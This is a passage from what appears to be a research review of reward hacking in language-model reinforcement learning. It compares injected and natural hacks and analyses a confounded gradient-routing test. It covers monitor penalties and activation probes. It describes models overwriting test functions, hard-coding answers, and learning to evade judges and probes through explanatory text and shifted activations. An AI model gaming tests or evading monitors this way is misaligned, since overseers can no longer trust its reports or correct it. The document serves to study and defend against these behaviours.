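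Natural hacking varies between models. Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B tried to overwrite the tests from the first step, and their successful hacks rose sharply after about 25 steps. Qwen3-4B almost never tried before training, and its successful hacks took three or four times as long to rise. One possible reason is that Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B predate the routine use of reinforcement learning with automatic graders. Wu and Tang chose them to keep the effects of earlier reinforcement learning out of their results.

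### When hacking fails to emerge

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, tried to produce natural hacking with about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploit, each with its own flawed grader. The team trained Qwen3 models, mainly with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and varied the number of turns, the mix of exploits and the training settings. In the published run, measured hacking rose about a fifth as fast as the reward. Many of the apparent hacks were genuine but buggy attempts that passed weak tests.

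The team then fine-tuned several models on 371 examples covering 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B each found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS exploited about 25% of the time and Qwen3-32B less than 5%. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen3's low rate of unprompted exploits also explains the slow reinforcement learning.

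But Qwen3-4B hacked in every unmodified LeetCode run, so the model family can't be the whole explanation. The same few lines of code earn the full reward on every LeetCode problem. In EleutherAI's set, an exploit learned on one problem earns nothing on a problem with a different flaw, so each exploit gets far less reinforcement.

*A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, a LessWrong post, reports seven failed attempts to get Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a half-billion-parameter model, to learn to exploit a flawed reward. The true goal was to solve Wordle, a word-guessing game, in few turns. The flawed rewards counted colored letter tiles, and in some versions a longer game could collect more of them. At first, exploiting the flaw earned only 0.03 to 0.04 more reward than playing well, and training mostly produced better players. The sixth attempt raised the difference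 to about 1.2. Its games grew to an average of six turns around groups 60 to 80, then shortened to 3.75 by group 100. The seventh attempt, without a KL penalty, also failed.

The temporary rise is weak evidence of hacking. The honest player had trained on 100 groups, each with eight games on one secret word. If the sixth attempt used the same setup and each figure comes from a single group, one hard word could have caused the longer games. A hundred such groups would also contain only 800 games, about as many samples as three steps of a LeetCode run.

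The experimenter finally produced reward-hacking models by fine-tuning the model on moves from a scripted player that pursued the flawed reward. The most interesting one solved 64.5% of games, up from 53.0%, but its score for solving quickly fell from 0.245 to 0.207. One recipe of this kind first appeared to lower the score by 0.051, but two repeats changed it by only −0.002 and +0.002, and the experimenter withdrew the result.

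These failures are a reason to inject hacks, but they also make the results harder to interpret. Injection might only bring forward a hack that the model would have found later. It might also create hacking in a model that would otherwise not have hacked, like six of the eight models in Countdown-Code under reinforcement learning alone. A suppression method that works in the second case has removed an injected hack, which is weak evidence that it would stop a model from discovering one itself. A control run without injections helps distinguish the two cases if it is long enough for a slow natural hack to appear.

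### Injected and natural hacks compared

No one appears to have compared injected and natural hacks on all these features in one model. The evidence comes from different experiments and is much stronger for some features than for others:

| Feature | Injected hack | Natural hack | Evidence for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Can be close to zero | High enough for the model to sample | Measured for reasoning text, inferred for exploit code |
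| Style and length | Set by the source | Set by the model, and can change during training | Inferred |
| Failed and partial attempts | Absent if the experimenter stores only successes | Common | Measured in natural runs; a design choice in injection |
| Variety of strategies | Limited by the stored examples | Often several, but sometimes one | One measurement on seeded hacks, in different models |
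| Timing | Starts when the experimenter chooses | After about 25 to 100 steps on LeetCode | Measured in natural runs; a design choice in injection |
| Problem difficulty | Any problem with a stored exploit | Mostly where honest answers fail | Measured in natural runs; a design choice in injection |
| Reasoning before the exploit | Set by the source | Often unrelated to the exploit at first, later explicit | Measured after fine-tuning, not after injection |

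### Probability and style

The best measurements of probability come from a separate experiment by EleutherAI on early warning signs of hacking. The team fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on one set of exploits and tested it on other kinds. It then started the model's reasoning with text from three sources and measured how likely the model found that text, and how often an exploit followed. These are the results at the start of fine-tuning:

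| Source of the reasoning | Log-probability of first 5 words | Exploits after 5 words | Log-probability of first 100 words | Exploits after 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the same model, fine-tuned on exploits | −15.8 | 4.1% | −145.9 | 18.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on exploits | −44.5 | 3.8% | −264.9 | 3.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, prompted to write exploit reasoning | −28.8 | 0.5% | −327.9 | 0.9% |

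If these are natural logarithms, the model typically assigned Qwen's first five words a probability about three trillion times lower than it assigned the first five words from its own copy. How off-policy an injected text is therefore depends heavily on its source.

Even the copy's text was a poor guide to the model's own hacks. EleutherAI used that text, with importance ratios, to estimate how often the model would hack unaided. At checkpoint 15 the estimate was 0.000005%, while direct sampling gave 0.45%. The copy's reasoning had missed nearly all the ways the model arrived at exploits.

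For exploit code, the difference is inferred, but the sampling settings make the inference safe. Under the sampling limit that Deng and colleagues used, a token with a probability above 95% is always chosen. A natural hack must therefore begin on a problem, and at a point in the code, where the model is somewhat unsure how to continue, while a stored exploit can begin anywhere.

The Wordle post measured the distance between whole models. It used 2,000 recorded games by an honest player and calculated what share of them would still count, after importance weighting, as evidence about another player. The share was 0.64 for a harmless variant, 0.48 for the sixth GRPO attempt and 0.00 for all three manufactured hackers in the test. But it was also only 0.03 for an honest player that had improved a lot, so a value near zero indicates distance from the recorded player, not necessarily hacking.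 The test also included no natural hacker for comparison, because none had emerged.

How injected and natural hacks differ in style depends partly on where the injected hacks come from. In the LeetCode runs, Qwen3-4B often added comments that made a hack look legitimate, while the stored exploit for the n-queens puzzle openly labels its answer a placeholder. A judge that reads comments would catch the stored exploit more easily. But if an experimenter collects exploits from a model that has already learned to hack, their style would resemble that of hacks from late in a natural run more than early ones. There seems to be no published comparison of length, and a natural hack isn't necessarily short, because it can contain a full but wrong solution as well as the fake tests.

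### Attempts, strategies and timing

The lack of failed exploits in the injected data may matter more than the difference in style. Suppose five of the 16 answers in a group overwrite the tests, four with assertions that fail and one with a print statement. The print statement gets an advantage of +3.87 and the four failed versions get −0.26, the same as an ordinary wrong answer, so the update favors one form of overwriting over another. When an injected exploit is the only answer that touches the tests, the update favors overwriting over honest attempts. A model that finds the hack itself has learned from both comparisons, while a model trained on a stock of perfect exploits may have learned only from the second.

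When a response solves the problem correctly but also overwrites the tests, a suppression method has to treat it as a hack or as honest work, and the choice affects what the model learns. This choice doesn't arise if all the injected exploits fail the true tests.

Natural hacks can also be varied. Besides using empty functions and print statements, Qwen3-4B wrote incorrect test cases to match its own wrong solution, tested only the examples from the problem statement, and defined comparison functions that never raised an error. A researcher could inject all of these, but would have to know about them first.

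Only Khalifa and colleagues have measured how the hacking strategies differ, and they studied seeding rather than injection. In Countdown-Code, nearly all the hacks by Qwen2.5-7B, which had been seeded with demonstrations, rewrote the test file. Qwen2.5-3B, which learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone, never edited that file and instead changed the target number to match an expression it could compute. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the demonstrations taught a particular way of cheating.

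This is plausible, since some of the demonstrations altered the test, but the two models also differ in size. A fairer comparison would use Qwen2.5-3B with and without the fine-tuning. The result also doesn't show that natural hacking is always more varied, because the 3B model changed the target in all its hacks.

The most frequent flaw at the start doesn't always become the final strategy. Deng and colleagues ran a second environment in which the grader checked only the examples shown in the prompt. Early on, most answers that passed by luck were ordinary wrong solutions. Clear hard-coding of the examples was much rarer, but it came to dominate. A researcher who used early samples to choose which exploits to inject might have chosen the wrong behavior.

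An injected hack can reach the model earlier in training than a natural one. Injection can begin at the first step, before any reinforcement learning, whereas Qwen3-4B's natural hack took over only after dozens of steps in which the model had also practiced honest solving. A model that learns the exploit at step 1 may never acquire those honest skills, and an experimenter who later tests it could blame the suppression method for weak performance caused by the early start. This is an inference, which an experimenter could check by starting the injections at step 80.

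### Difficulty and reasoning

Honest successes weaken injected hacks and hacks the model finds itself in the same way, but the two can occur on different problems. An experimenter can inject hacks for any problem, including ones the model solves easily, while Phi-4-mini, left to find its own hacks, stopped hacking altogether when the problems were easy enough.

Natural hacks may also spread from particular problems. Deng and colleagues fitted a simulator to their training records and used it to estimate how strongly hacking on one problem raises hacking on others. In the environment with visible examples, one of the problems ranked most influential asks for the number of ways to color a grid. The model's hack returned stored answers for three grid sizes and 0 for everything else. Injecting exploits evenly across all problems would remove this pattern, though the influence of each problem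 is a simulator estimate, not a direct measurement.

A model may hack by accident before it hacks deliberately. EleutherAI looked at cases where GPT-OSS-20B used kinds of exploits absent from its fine-tuning, and searched the model's reasoning for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass". At checkpoint 15, 62.5% of 56 exploits had no such word in the reasoning. By checkpoint 44, only 16.7% of 192 exploits had none, and when one did appear, it typically first came 41% of the way through the reasoning.

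By contrast, the copy of the model that supplied the reasoning text often turned to the exploit within the first four words of its reasoning. EleutherAI had fine-tuned it directly on the tested kinds of exploit, using examples without any reasoning. After the same training, Qwen3-8B usually turned to the exploit only halfway through its reasoning or later. Training directly on exploits can therefore lead a model to reason openly about them even when the examples contain no reasoning, but the effect depends on the model. These models learned the exploits by fine-tuning, so models that discover hacks during reinforcement learning might reason differently.

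*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) provides some evidence from GRPO itself. Its TRACE score cuts a model's reasoning short at different points and measures how early the model can earn the reward. The score rose sharply when Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct began to use a loophole, because the model then needed less of its reasoning to get the reward. In a model that didn't hack, the score fell during training. Whether it would also rise in a model that learned from injected exploits depends partly on whether those exploits came with reasoning. The LeetCode runs can't be used to test this, because Qwen3-4B trained with its thinking mode off and its only explanations were code comments.

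## How did injected hacks mislead a test of gradient routing?

In one case, injected hacks made gradient routing look far better at suppressing reward hacking than it was. wassname, an independent researcher, described the case on the forum LessWrong in mid-2026. Gradient routing confines what a model learns from certain examples to a part of the network that the experimenter can later remove. wassname tested whether it could suppress reward hacking without anyone labeling the hacks, and at first it seemed to work perfectly. But it worked just as well when the training code sorted the model's answers with an unrelated vector for the difference between vampires and werewolves.

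### Gradient routing and absorption

In ordinary training, every example can change every trainable weight. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced a way to choose which parts of the network learn from which examples. They put a mask $m$ on an activation $a$, one of the numbers that a layer passes to the next:

$$x=m\,a+(1-m)\,\operatorname{stop}(a)$$

The stop function keeps the value of $a$ but blocks its gradient. The next layer therefore gets the same value whatever the mask is, and the model's output doesn't change. The mask only multiplies the gradient by $m$. If $m$ is 0, the weights that produce the activation get no gradient through it.

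To remove an unwanted behavior from a language model, Cloud and colleagues add new neurons, route examples of the behavior to them during training, and then delete them. wassname used two LoRA adapters instead. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes a model's original weight matrix $W$ and trains a small correction to it, the product of two thin matrices $B$ and $A$. With a deployed adapter ($d$) and a quarantine adapter ($q$), each adapted layer computes

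$$Wx+B_dA_dx+B_qA_qx$$

When the training code classifies a rollout as a hack, it updates only the quarantine adapter. After training, the experimenter removes what the quarantine adapter learned and keeps the rest. Classification doesn't change the rewards, so undetected hacks get no more reward than detected ones. This is an advantage over penalizing detected hacks, which makes undetected hacks comparatively more rewarding.

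No classifier catches every hack, so gradient routing depends heavily on what happens to the ones it misses. Cloud and colleagues propose an effect they call absorption, in which the caught hacks build up features for hacking in the quarantine adapter. Those features then also help produce the missed hacks, so the deployed adapter has less to learn from them.

Most of the evidence for absorption comes from outside reinforcement learning on language models. Cloud and colleagues trained a 303-million-parameter language model and routed the word "California" to a single coordinate of its internal state. Afterwards that coordinate was also associated with Oregon, Colorado and Sacramento, which they had not routed. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tested a related method on a synthetic bilingual dataset and found that very little information from unlabeled examples leaked into the rest of the network.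 By wassname's reading, that method still works when 40% to 50% of the labels are missing.

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, used gradient routing against reward hacking in reinforcement learning on models with up to 8 billion parameters and in supervised fine-tuning of a 32-billion-parameter model. They call their evidence for absorption weak and suggest two other reasons why routing might suppress hacks that the classifier misses. First, a model that already hacks in ways the classifier catches gains less from other hacks, so those may never spread. Second, if the quarantine adapter already makes a missed hack likely, the hack produces a smaller update.

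### A classifier made from 20 pairs

Routing needs something to decide which rollouts are hacks. wassname hoped to avoid labels because future models may find hacks that nobody has seen before. The replacement was a steering vector, a direction in the model's internal activations that stands for a concept. About 20 LeetCode problems each came with a cheating solution and a clean one. The model read both, and the vector was the average difference between its activations $h$:

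$$v=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(h_i^{\text{hack}}-h_i^{\text{clean}}\right)$$

Researchers usually add such a vector to a model's activations to change its behavior, but here it served as a classifier. If the activations for a rollout point strongly along $v$, the rollout is probably a hack and goes to quarantine. Rollouts with uncertain scores can update both adapters.

Since absorption should handle missed hacks, wassname was more concerned about false alarms. If the classifier flags an honest solution, only the quarantine adapter learns from it, and the experimenter later discards what it learned. This concern is reasonable but, as wassname acknowledges, untested, because the earlier studies of gradient routing varied only the share of missing labels. The main experiment by Ward and colleagues doesn't test it either, because their monitor misses certain kinds of hack but doesn't flag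 honest answers.

### The injected run

The experiment used Qwen3-4B and the LeetCode environment in which the model can overwrite `run_tests()`. wassname reduced each step from 256 rollouts to about 32 so that the work would fit on one RTX 6000 graphics card. In each of the first 30 steps, about four rollouts were injected hacks and 28 were the model's own, for a total of roughly 120 injected hacks among 960 samples. Training then continued without injections to step 60.

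This cut the time for a run from more than 40 hours to five. The whole run used about 1,920 rollouts, whereas in the original environment the model wrote more than 20,000 before hacks outnumbered correct answers.

wassname then tested the models on 32 held-out problems, without the quarantine adapter where there was one:

| How the training code sorted rollouts | Deployed hacking rate |
|---|---|
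| No routing | 0.323 |
| Vector for hack versus clean solution | 0.000 |
| Vector for vampires versus werewolves | 0.000 |
| Random direction | 0.094 |

The first two rows alone would have looked like a success. Without routing, the model hacked on about a third of the problems, and at that rate the chance of seeing no hacks in 32 answers is about four in a million.

### Why the placebo exposed the problem

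The vampire vector was a placebo. Like the hack vector, it represents a real contrast in meaning, but one unrelated to code or cheating. If the hack vector had worked because it represented hacking, the placebo should have done much worse. It did equally well, so some other difference between the rollouts must have been enough to sort them.

wassname traced this difference to the injected samples. All of them were hacks, and no honest solutions came from the same source. In the first 30 steps, the samples therefore fell into these groups:

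| | Injected | Written by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks | About 120 | Almost none at first |
| Honest solutions and failed attempts | None | Nearly all of about 840 |

At Qwen3-4B's initial rate of 0.09%, 840 answers would contain fewer than one attempted hack on average. Early in training, the hacks and the injected samples were therefore almost exactly the same set. A classifier could find nearly every hack just by detecting text the model hadn't written. This is the provenance confound, in which an experimenter credits a method with separating hacks from honest work when it only separates injected samples from the model's own.

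A vector about vampires can plausibly do this. Text from two sources differs in wording, comments, layout and how predictable the model finds it, and all of these affect the activations. If $\mu$ is the average activation for each source, the gap between the sources along a direction $v$ of length 1 is

$$v\cdot(\mu_{\text{injected}}-\mu_{\text{own}})$$

This gap can be large if the vector overlaps with any one of the many ways in which the texts differ, even if it doesn't represent hacking. Qwen3-4B's internal state has 2,560 coordinates, so a random direction typically captures only about 2% of the length of the full difference. Vectors made from text should capture more, because they tend to lie along directions in which texts vary. The results matched this expectation, with the placebo ahead of the random direction.

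Once the vector separates the sources, the injected hacks train only the quarantine adapter and the model's own answers train the deployed one, so removing the quarantine adapter removes the hack. The outcome is the same as if the vector had recognized cheating. The experiment was meant to work without labels, but the injection had in effect supplied about 120 correct ones.

This explanation fits the first half of the run better than the second. After step 30, the model wrote every hack itself, so a sample's source could no longer identify it as a hack. Deployed hacking still stayed close to zero until step 60. Absorption could explain that, since the quarantine adapter had already learned the exploit. Alternatively, the model's later hacks may have copied the style of the injected ones, and the vectors may have kept detecting that style. The run doesn't show which explanation is correct,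 though it may contain some real evidence of absorption.

wassname also mentions another way in which a placebo can work. A vector for almost any meaningful contrast may pick up a strong direction in the model's weights, often one that recent training has reinforced. In an example from elsewhere, a vector for top versus bottom shelf suppressed a model's awareness that it was being evaluated. In the injected run, the most recent training included a lot of hacks, so the placebo might have picked up hacking after all. The two explanations lead to different remedies. Injecting honest solutions from the same source would remove a clue about provenance, but it would not necessarily stop a vector from picking up whatever the model had just learned.

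The random direction is a weaker control than it appears. A LoRA adapter responds to only a few directions in its input, and the random direction, unlike the hack and vampire vectors, lay outside that small space. wassname takes the random direction's low hacking rate to mean that even a random direction could partly separate the samples, but one chosen from within the space would have been a fairer comparison.

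The difference in results is also small. A rate of 0.094 is three hacks in 32 answers. If the placebo and the random direction were equally effective and each was evaluated once, all three hacks would come from the same one of the two about 24% of the time. Zero hacks in 32 answers is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%. These calculations leave out the variation between training runs, which is large in this environment.

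### The same vectors on the model's own answers

wassname next ran the environment without injected samples and saved the first checkpoint at which the model had produced both a hack and a correct solution. The question was whether steering vectors could pick out hacks when the model had written everything.

The test compared hack vectors made from pairs of solutions that wassname wrote by hand with hack vectors made from pairs that the model generated for the same prompts. wassname tried many themes for the pairs, including philosophical ones, and kept the coding pairs because they scored best. The test also included the vampire placebo and a direction fitted to the true labels, which shows how well a single direction can do with perfect information.

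The score combines precision $P$, the share of flagged rollouts that really are hacks, with recall $R$, the share of hacks that the classifier flags:

$$F_{0.5}=\frac{1.25\,PR}{0.25\,P+R}$$

It gives more weight to precision. A classifier with a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.4 scores 0.67, but with the two values swapped it scores only 0.44. wassname measured the vectors at four places in the model:

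| Where the vector comes from | Hand-written pairs | Model's own pairs | Vampire placebo | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main internal state (residual stream) | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| Gradients of the weights | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| Inside the adapter, after $A$ | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Adapter output, after $B$ | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

The best vector made without true labels scored 0.45. If its precision and recall were equal, both would be 0.45, and more than half of the rollouts it sent to quarantine would not be hacks. wassname reports that full training runs confirmed the failure.

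Hack vectors from the model's own pairs did beat the placebo everywhere, by 0.07 to 0.25. Those from the hand-written pairs did worse than the vampire placebo in the gradients and better elsewhere. Even the direction fitted to the true labels never scored above 0.69, which suggests that a single direction describes these hacks poorly.

Small differences in the table probably mean little. Inside the adapter and at its output, vectors from the model's own pairs scored higher than the direction fitted to the true labels, which would be surprising if the scores were precise. The checkpoint came from the very beginning of hacking, when there were probably few hacks to score, so a few misclassified ones could change the scores a lot.

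### How much of the diagnosis rests on direct tests

The placebo and the classifier scores support different parts of wassname's explanation:

| Part of the explanation | Basis |
|---|---|
| An unrelated vector can suppress hacking when the hacks are injected | Tested with one placebo |
| The hack vectors are poor classifiers of the model's own hacks | Tested at one checkpoint |
| In the injected run, the vectors separated samples by source | Inferred |
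| With honest solutions injected too, the placebo would have failed | Inferred |

To test the third row directly, an experimenter would score the hack vector and the placebo on the batches from the injected run. High scores for both would show that both can separate injected hacks from the model's own answers. Testing the fourth row would mean repeating the run with four injected hacks and four injected honest solutions per step and checking whether the placebo stopped working.

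Without these tests, the argument compares two different measures, the deployed hacking rate in the injected run and classification scores in the later one. The comparison also depends on how common hacks were. Injected hacks made up 12.5% of each early batch. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of hacks and wrongly flags 5% of everything else. It scores 0.71 when 12.5% of rollouts are hacks, but 0.29 when only 2% are, because false alarms then outnumber the hacks it catches. Some of the vectors' poor performance on the model's own answers could therefore come from the rarity of hacks rather than from the loss of the clue about their source.

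The provenance confound remains the most likely explanation. A sample's source almost perfectly predicted whether it was a hack, and the placebo's success shows that the routing didn't need any information about hacking. That is enough to discard the original result, even if the exact clue the routing used is uncertain. wassname advises against injecting hacks like this to test gradient routing, and prefers to start from a saved checkpoint that has just begun to hack. Adding honest solutions from the same source helps, but the mix of samples would still differ from ordinary training.

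### Sorting hacks through the starting weights

Since the vectors were poor classifiers, wassname tried to do without a classifier by giving the two adapters different starting weights, so that the quarantine adapter would learn hacks more easily and absorb them.

The method builds on CorDA, which uses activations from task data to choose an adapter's initial weights. wassname initialized the two adapters with opposite signs of the hack-minus-clean direction, then trained both on every rollout. After 30 steps, the model's hack rate was 0.529. Resetting the quarantine adapter to its starting weights cut this by about 63%, to 0.195, and the model solved 17.2% of problems.

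In a control run, wassname reversed the signs, so the deployed adapter started closer to hacking. If the starting weights determined where the hack went, resetting the quarantine adapter should have left most of the hacking in place. Instead, the deployed model hacked at a rate of 0.22 and solved 15% of problems.

| Starting weights | Deployed hacking rate | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Quarantine adapter closer to hacking | 0.195 | 0.172 |
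| Deployed adapter closer to hacking | 0.22 | 0.15 |

wassname sees some effect of the sign here and calls the method a partial success. The numbers support a more skeptical reading. On 32 problems, the difference in hacking amounts to less than one answer. A full comparison would also need the control's hacking rate before the reset, but most of the reduction may have nothing to do with the hack direction. Resetting one of two adapters discards much of what the model learned, and a newly learned hack could weaken for that reason alone.

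Ward and colleagues showed how large this effect can be. They trained Qwen3-8B on Countdown-Code, the arithmetic task in which a model can cheat by rewriting the test. Without any countermeasure, the model cheated this way on most problems. When they trained two adapters on every rollout, without any routing, and then removed one, hacking fell to about 22% of the model's answers. wassname's injected run had no control of this kind, so removing an adapter might also account for part of the drop from 0.323 to 0.094 with the random direction.

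The hacks in the initialization runs were also probably not fully natural. wassname describes these runs as free of injected samples, but at Qwen3-4B's initial rate, their 960 answers (30 steps of 32 rollouts) would include about one attempted hack, far too few for the model to reach a hacking rate of 0.529. The runs probably began from a checkpoint that already hacked. One such published checkpoint, which Featherless' *vgrout-bootstrap-firsthack-s43* (2026) dates to June 13, had learned from the stock of injected demonstrations. If the runs used it, the model wrote every rollout during the test but had first learned the exploit from injected text.

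The records also conflict on how often a later checkpoint, saved after 20 steps, hacked. The checkpoint's own page, *vgrout-bootstrap-leetcode-s43*, gives a rate of about 9%, while *vGROUT first-hack bootstrap (Qwen3-4B, seed 43)* gives about 84% for the same checkpoint when deployed. A gap this large would greatly change the starting point of a test, though the different measurements may explain some of it.

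Gradient routing has better support than the vectors. In the Countdown-Code experiment, Qwen3-8B wrote all the rollouts, although Ward and colleagues had first fine-tuned it to raise its hacking rate to 4.7%. Their monitor flagged only answers that replaced the test with one that always passes. With routing, the model used this hack in up to 38% of its answers during training. Removing the quarantine adapter brought hacking of every kind close to zero, and the model solved about 16 percentage points more problems than before training. But the monitor was a rule for a hack the experimenters already knew about, and wassname had hoped to make that knowledge unnecessary.

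## Which suppression methods can injected hacks test?

Injected hacks can make a suppression method look better or worse than it is. Injection makes the test easier for methods that have to recognize hacks, because the injected text differs from the model's own in many ways and never changes in response to training. It makes the test harder for methods that keep the model from discovering a hack, because it supplies the hack anyway. Apart from wassname's gradient-routing experiment, no one appears to have tested the same method on both injected and natural hacks, so any estimate of the bias has to be inferred from how the method works.

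### Penalties and screening

The most direct methods rely on a monitor, which is a rule, a classifier or another model that flags suspected hacks. In *Steering RL Training*, Ariahw, Engels and Nanda tested two ways of using one. A penalty subtracts 3.0 from a flagged answer's reward, the same amount that a correct solution earns. Screening removes the flagged answer, so it affects neither the update nor the group's average. They ran each combination three times on the LeetCode problems, with hacks that Qwen3-4B discovered itself:

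| Monitor | With a penalty | With screening |
|---|---|---|
| Exact labels | About 0% hacking | 0.9% hacking |
| Exact labels, 10% of them flipped at random | 15% on average; one run learned to hack | More hacking than with the penalty |
| Probe (a small classifier that reads the model's activations) | 0%; no run learned to hack | One run learned to hack |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as a judge | No run above 20% | Two runs learned to hack |

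With exact labels, the models solved more problems than a model trained without the loophole. Screening allowed a little hacking because it removed only complete hacks. Failed attempts to overwrite the tests stayed in the training data and became more common, and *Steering RL Training* suggests that this indirectly promoted hacking.

Suppose a monitor with exact labels screens a batch of four injected exploits and 28 of the model's own answers. It removes the four exploits, and the model trains on the other 28, as it would have without injection. Hacking stays near zero because Qwen3-4B rarely hacks on its own. A monitor that recognized only the source of the text would do equally well. If the stored exploits were all successful, the test would also exclude the indirect route through failed attempts.

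A penalty can turn an injected hack into an off-policy negative example, depending on the rest of the group. If the model's own 15 answers all fail, a penalty of 3.0 leaves the exploit with a reward of 0.5, the same as the failures, so every advantage is zero and the penalty has the same effect as screening. If three of the 15 are correct, the same penalty gives the exploit an advantage of −0.48. A penalty of 4.0, which *Steering RL Training* considers for imperfect monitors, puts the exploit's reward below that of the failures and gives it an advantage of −3.87 in a group with no correct answers.

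The update then lowers the probability of text that the model would almost never write. This could give the method an unfair advantage by making the exploit less likely before the model has found it, whereas a penalty on natural hacks can act only after the model has sampled one. Such updates could also lower accuracy in a way that a test with natural hacks would not show. Updates against another model's failed answers probably lowered accuracy in this way for Liu and colleagues.

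### Monitors that the model learns to evade

The same team's later paper, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, reports less encouraging results for realistic monitors. It used ten runs per method instead of three, and 400 training steps instead of 200. Most runs still learned to hack when the penalty was based on a probe or a judge.

The later paper's monitors were also given less information about the hack than the earlier ones. The earlier probe was trained on hacks on these LeetCode problems, and the earlier judge's instructions listed overwriting the evaluation function as an example. The later standard probe was trained on unrelated examples of deception and sycophancy, and the later judge had only a general description of reward hacking. A probe trained on hacks from the LeetCode setting suppressed hacking again.

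The model learned to get past the monitors during training. In training with the judge, the share of hacks with a block of explanation after the code rose from 5% to 29%, and the share that printed labeled test cases rose from 5% to 21%. The judge's accuracy fell by 43% in the three runs examined, and the accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34% on the same runs. In training with the probe, the model first adopted hacks that the probe already missed. Later, its internal activations also shifted, so the probe gave lower scores to the same kind of text.

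Simulated monitors with random errors, at 70% and 90% accuracy, matched or outperformed probes and judges that were at least as accurate before training, because random errors have no pattern for the model to exploit. But a penalty from a 90%-accurate monitor works only if honest answers get enough reward. A hack that escapes detection one time in ten gets an average reward of 0.8. That is more than the 0.5 for an honest failure, but less than the average of about 1.25 for an honest attempt when the model solves 35% of problems.

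Stored exploits can't adapt to evade a monitor. A monitor that catches 90% of them at step 1 will catch about 90% at step 30, so the injection phase mostly measures the monitor's accuracy before training. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions* found that this accuracy poorly predicts how well a monitor works during training. The model can begin to evade the monitor only once it writes its own hacks, so a test that ends soon after the injections stop would miss the evasion.

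A probe trained on the same exploits that are injected would have a further advantage. The team's LeetCode probe was trained on hacks from three training runs. When they repeated those runs with the probe in place, the activations didn't shift at all. In seven runs with the problems in a different order, the probe still suppressed hacking, but the activations shifted as much as they had with the standard probe. The probe did best on runs that closely matched its training data, so a probe would probably do even better on exact copies of its training data.

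Injection would also hide a tradeoff in how strongly to penalize hacking. Weak penalties failed to stop natural hacking. When the penalty grew with the monitor's score and had twice the weight of the correctness reward, 40% of runs ended with the model producing only incorrect answers that the probe scored as harmless. Screening with a probe prevented the shift in activations, but the model could still learn the hacks that the probe missed. An experimenter who tuned the penalty on injected exploits would see none of these effects until the model began to hack by itself.

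### Scores from activations and gradients

Wu and Tang's method, Advantage Modification, uses no examples of hacks. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences about everyday situations, with one sentence in each pair describing an illegitimate shortcut and the other an honest approach. They then calculated a shortcut direction from 60 of the pairs in the same way as wassname's hack vector. During training, each answer gets a score $s_i$ for how far its activations point in that direction, which the method then compares with the rest of the group:

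$$z_i=\frac{s_i-\operatorname{mean}(s)}{\max(\operatorname{std}(s),\,0.1)}$$

An answer with a score at or below the group's average keeps its reward. Above the average, the more successful version of the method scales the reward $r_i$ down, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which rises from 0.5 toward 1 as $z_i$ grows:

$$r'_i=r_i\big(1-\alpha\,\sigma(z_i)\big)\quad\text{if } z_i>0$$

GRPO then calculates the advantages from the new rewards. (Wu and Tang write that the score comes from the prompt's last token. That would give every answer in a group the same score and the method would do nothing, so the score presumably comes from the answer.)

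With $\alpha=2$, it reduced natural hacking more than the alternatives did:

| Method | Phi-4-mini: hacks | Phi-4-mini: problems solved | Llama-3.2-3B: hacks | Llama-3.2-3B: problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Removing the shortcut direction while the model writes | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
| Penalty from Claude Haiku 4.5 as a judge | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
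| Advantage Modification, subtracting from the reward | 64.8% | 4.2% | 47.8% | 3.0% |
| Advantage Modification, scaling the reward | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |

It also reduced hacking from 79.0% to 18.1% in Qwen3-4B and from 75.2% to 16.0% in Qwen3-8B. The judge's results were fairly close, and the table doesn't show how much hacking rates varied between runs, so the ranking of the top two methods is less certain than their advantage over no countermeasure.

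The results depended heavily on the strength of the penalty. With $\alpha=1$, Phi-4-mini still hacked 84.0% of the time, probably because the formula gives a hack one standard deviation above the group's average score a reward of 0.94, which is more than an honest failure gets. With $\alpha=2$, the same hack gets −1.62. But an honest solution that scores even slightly above average also loses its whole reward, so the method depends on how accurately the direction separates hacks from honest solutions.

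The shortcut direction detected natural hacks with an area under the ROC curve of 97, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect separation. Three control directions (verbosity, formality and code style) scored between 51 and 57. These controls resemble wassname's vampire vector, but Wu and Tang tested them only for detection, not in the full method.

Injection could undermine this comparison, because stored exploits may well differ from the model's answers in verbosity, formality and code style. If one injected exploit in a group of 16 scores far from the others on any direction, its $z$ approaches 3.87 however small the gap is in absolute terms, provided the scores vary enough to clear the floor of 0.1. Its reward then drops from 3.5 to about −3.4, and among 15 failures its advantage flips from +3.87 to −3.87. The method would appear to work perfectly even if the direction only distinguished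 injected text from the model's own.

The bias could also go the other way. If the exploit's score is far below the others, each of the model's own answers has a $z$ of about +0.26. A correct honest solution then gets −0.45, while the exploit keeps its full 3.5. The method would appear to encourage hacking, even though the direction might separate the model's own hacks well.

Gradients are another internal signal. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, introduced GRIFT, which calculates how a model's weights would have to change to make a given answer more likely:

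$$g(x,y)=-\nabla_\phi\sum_t\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

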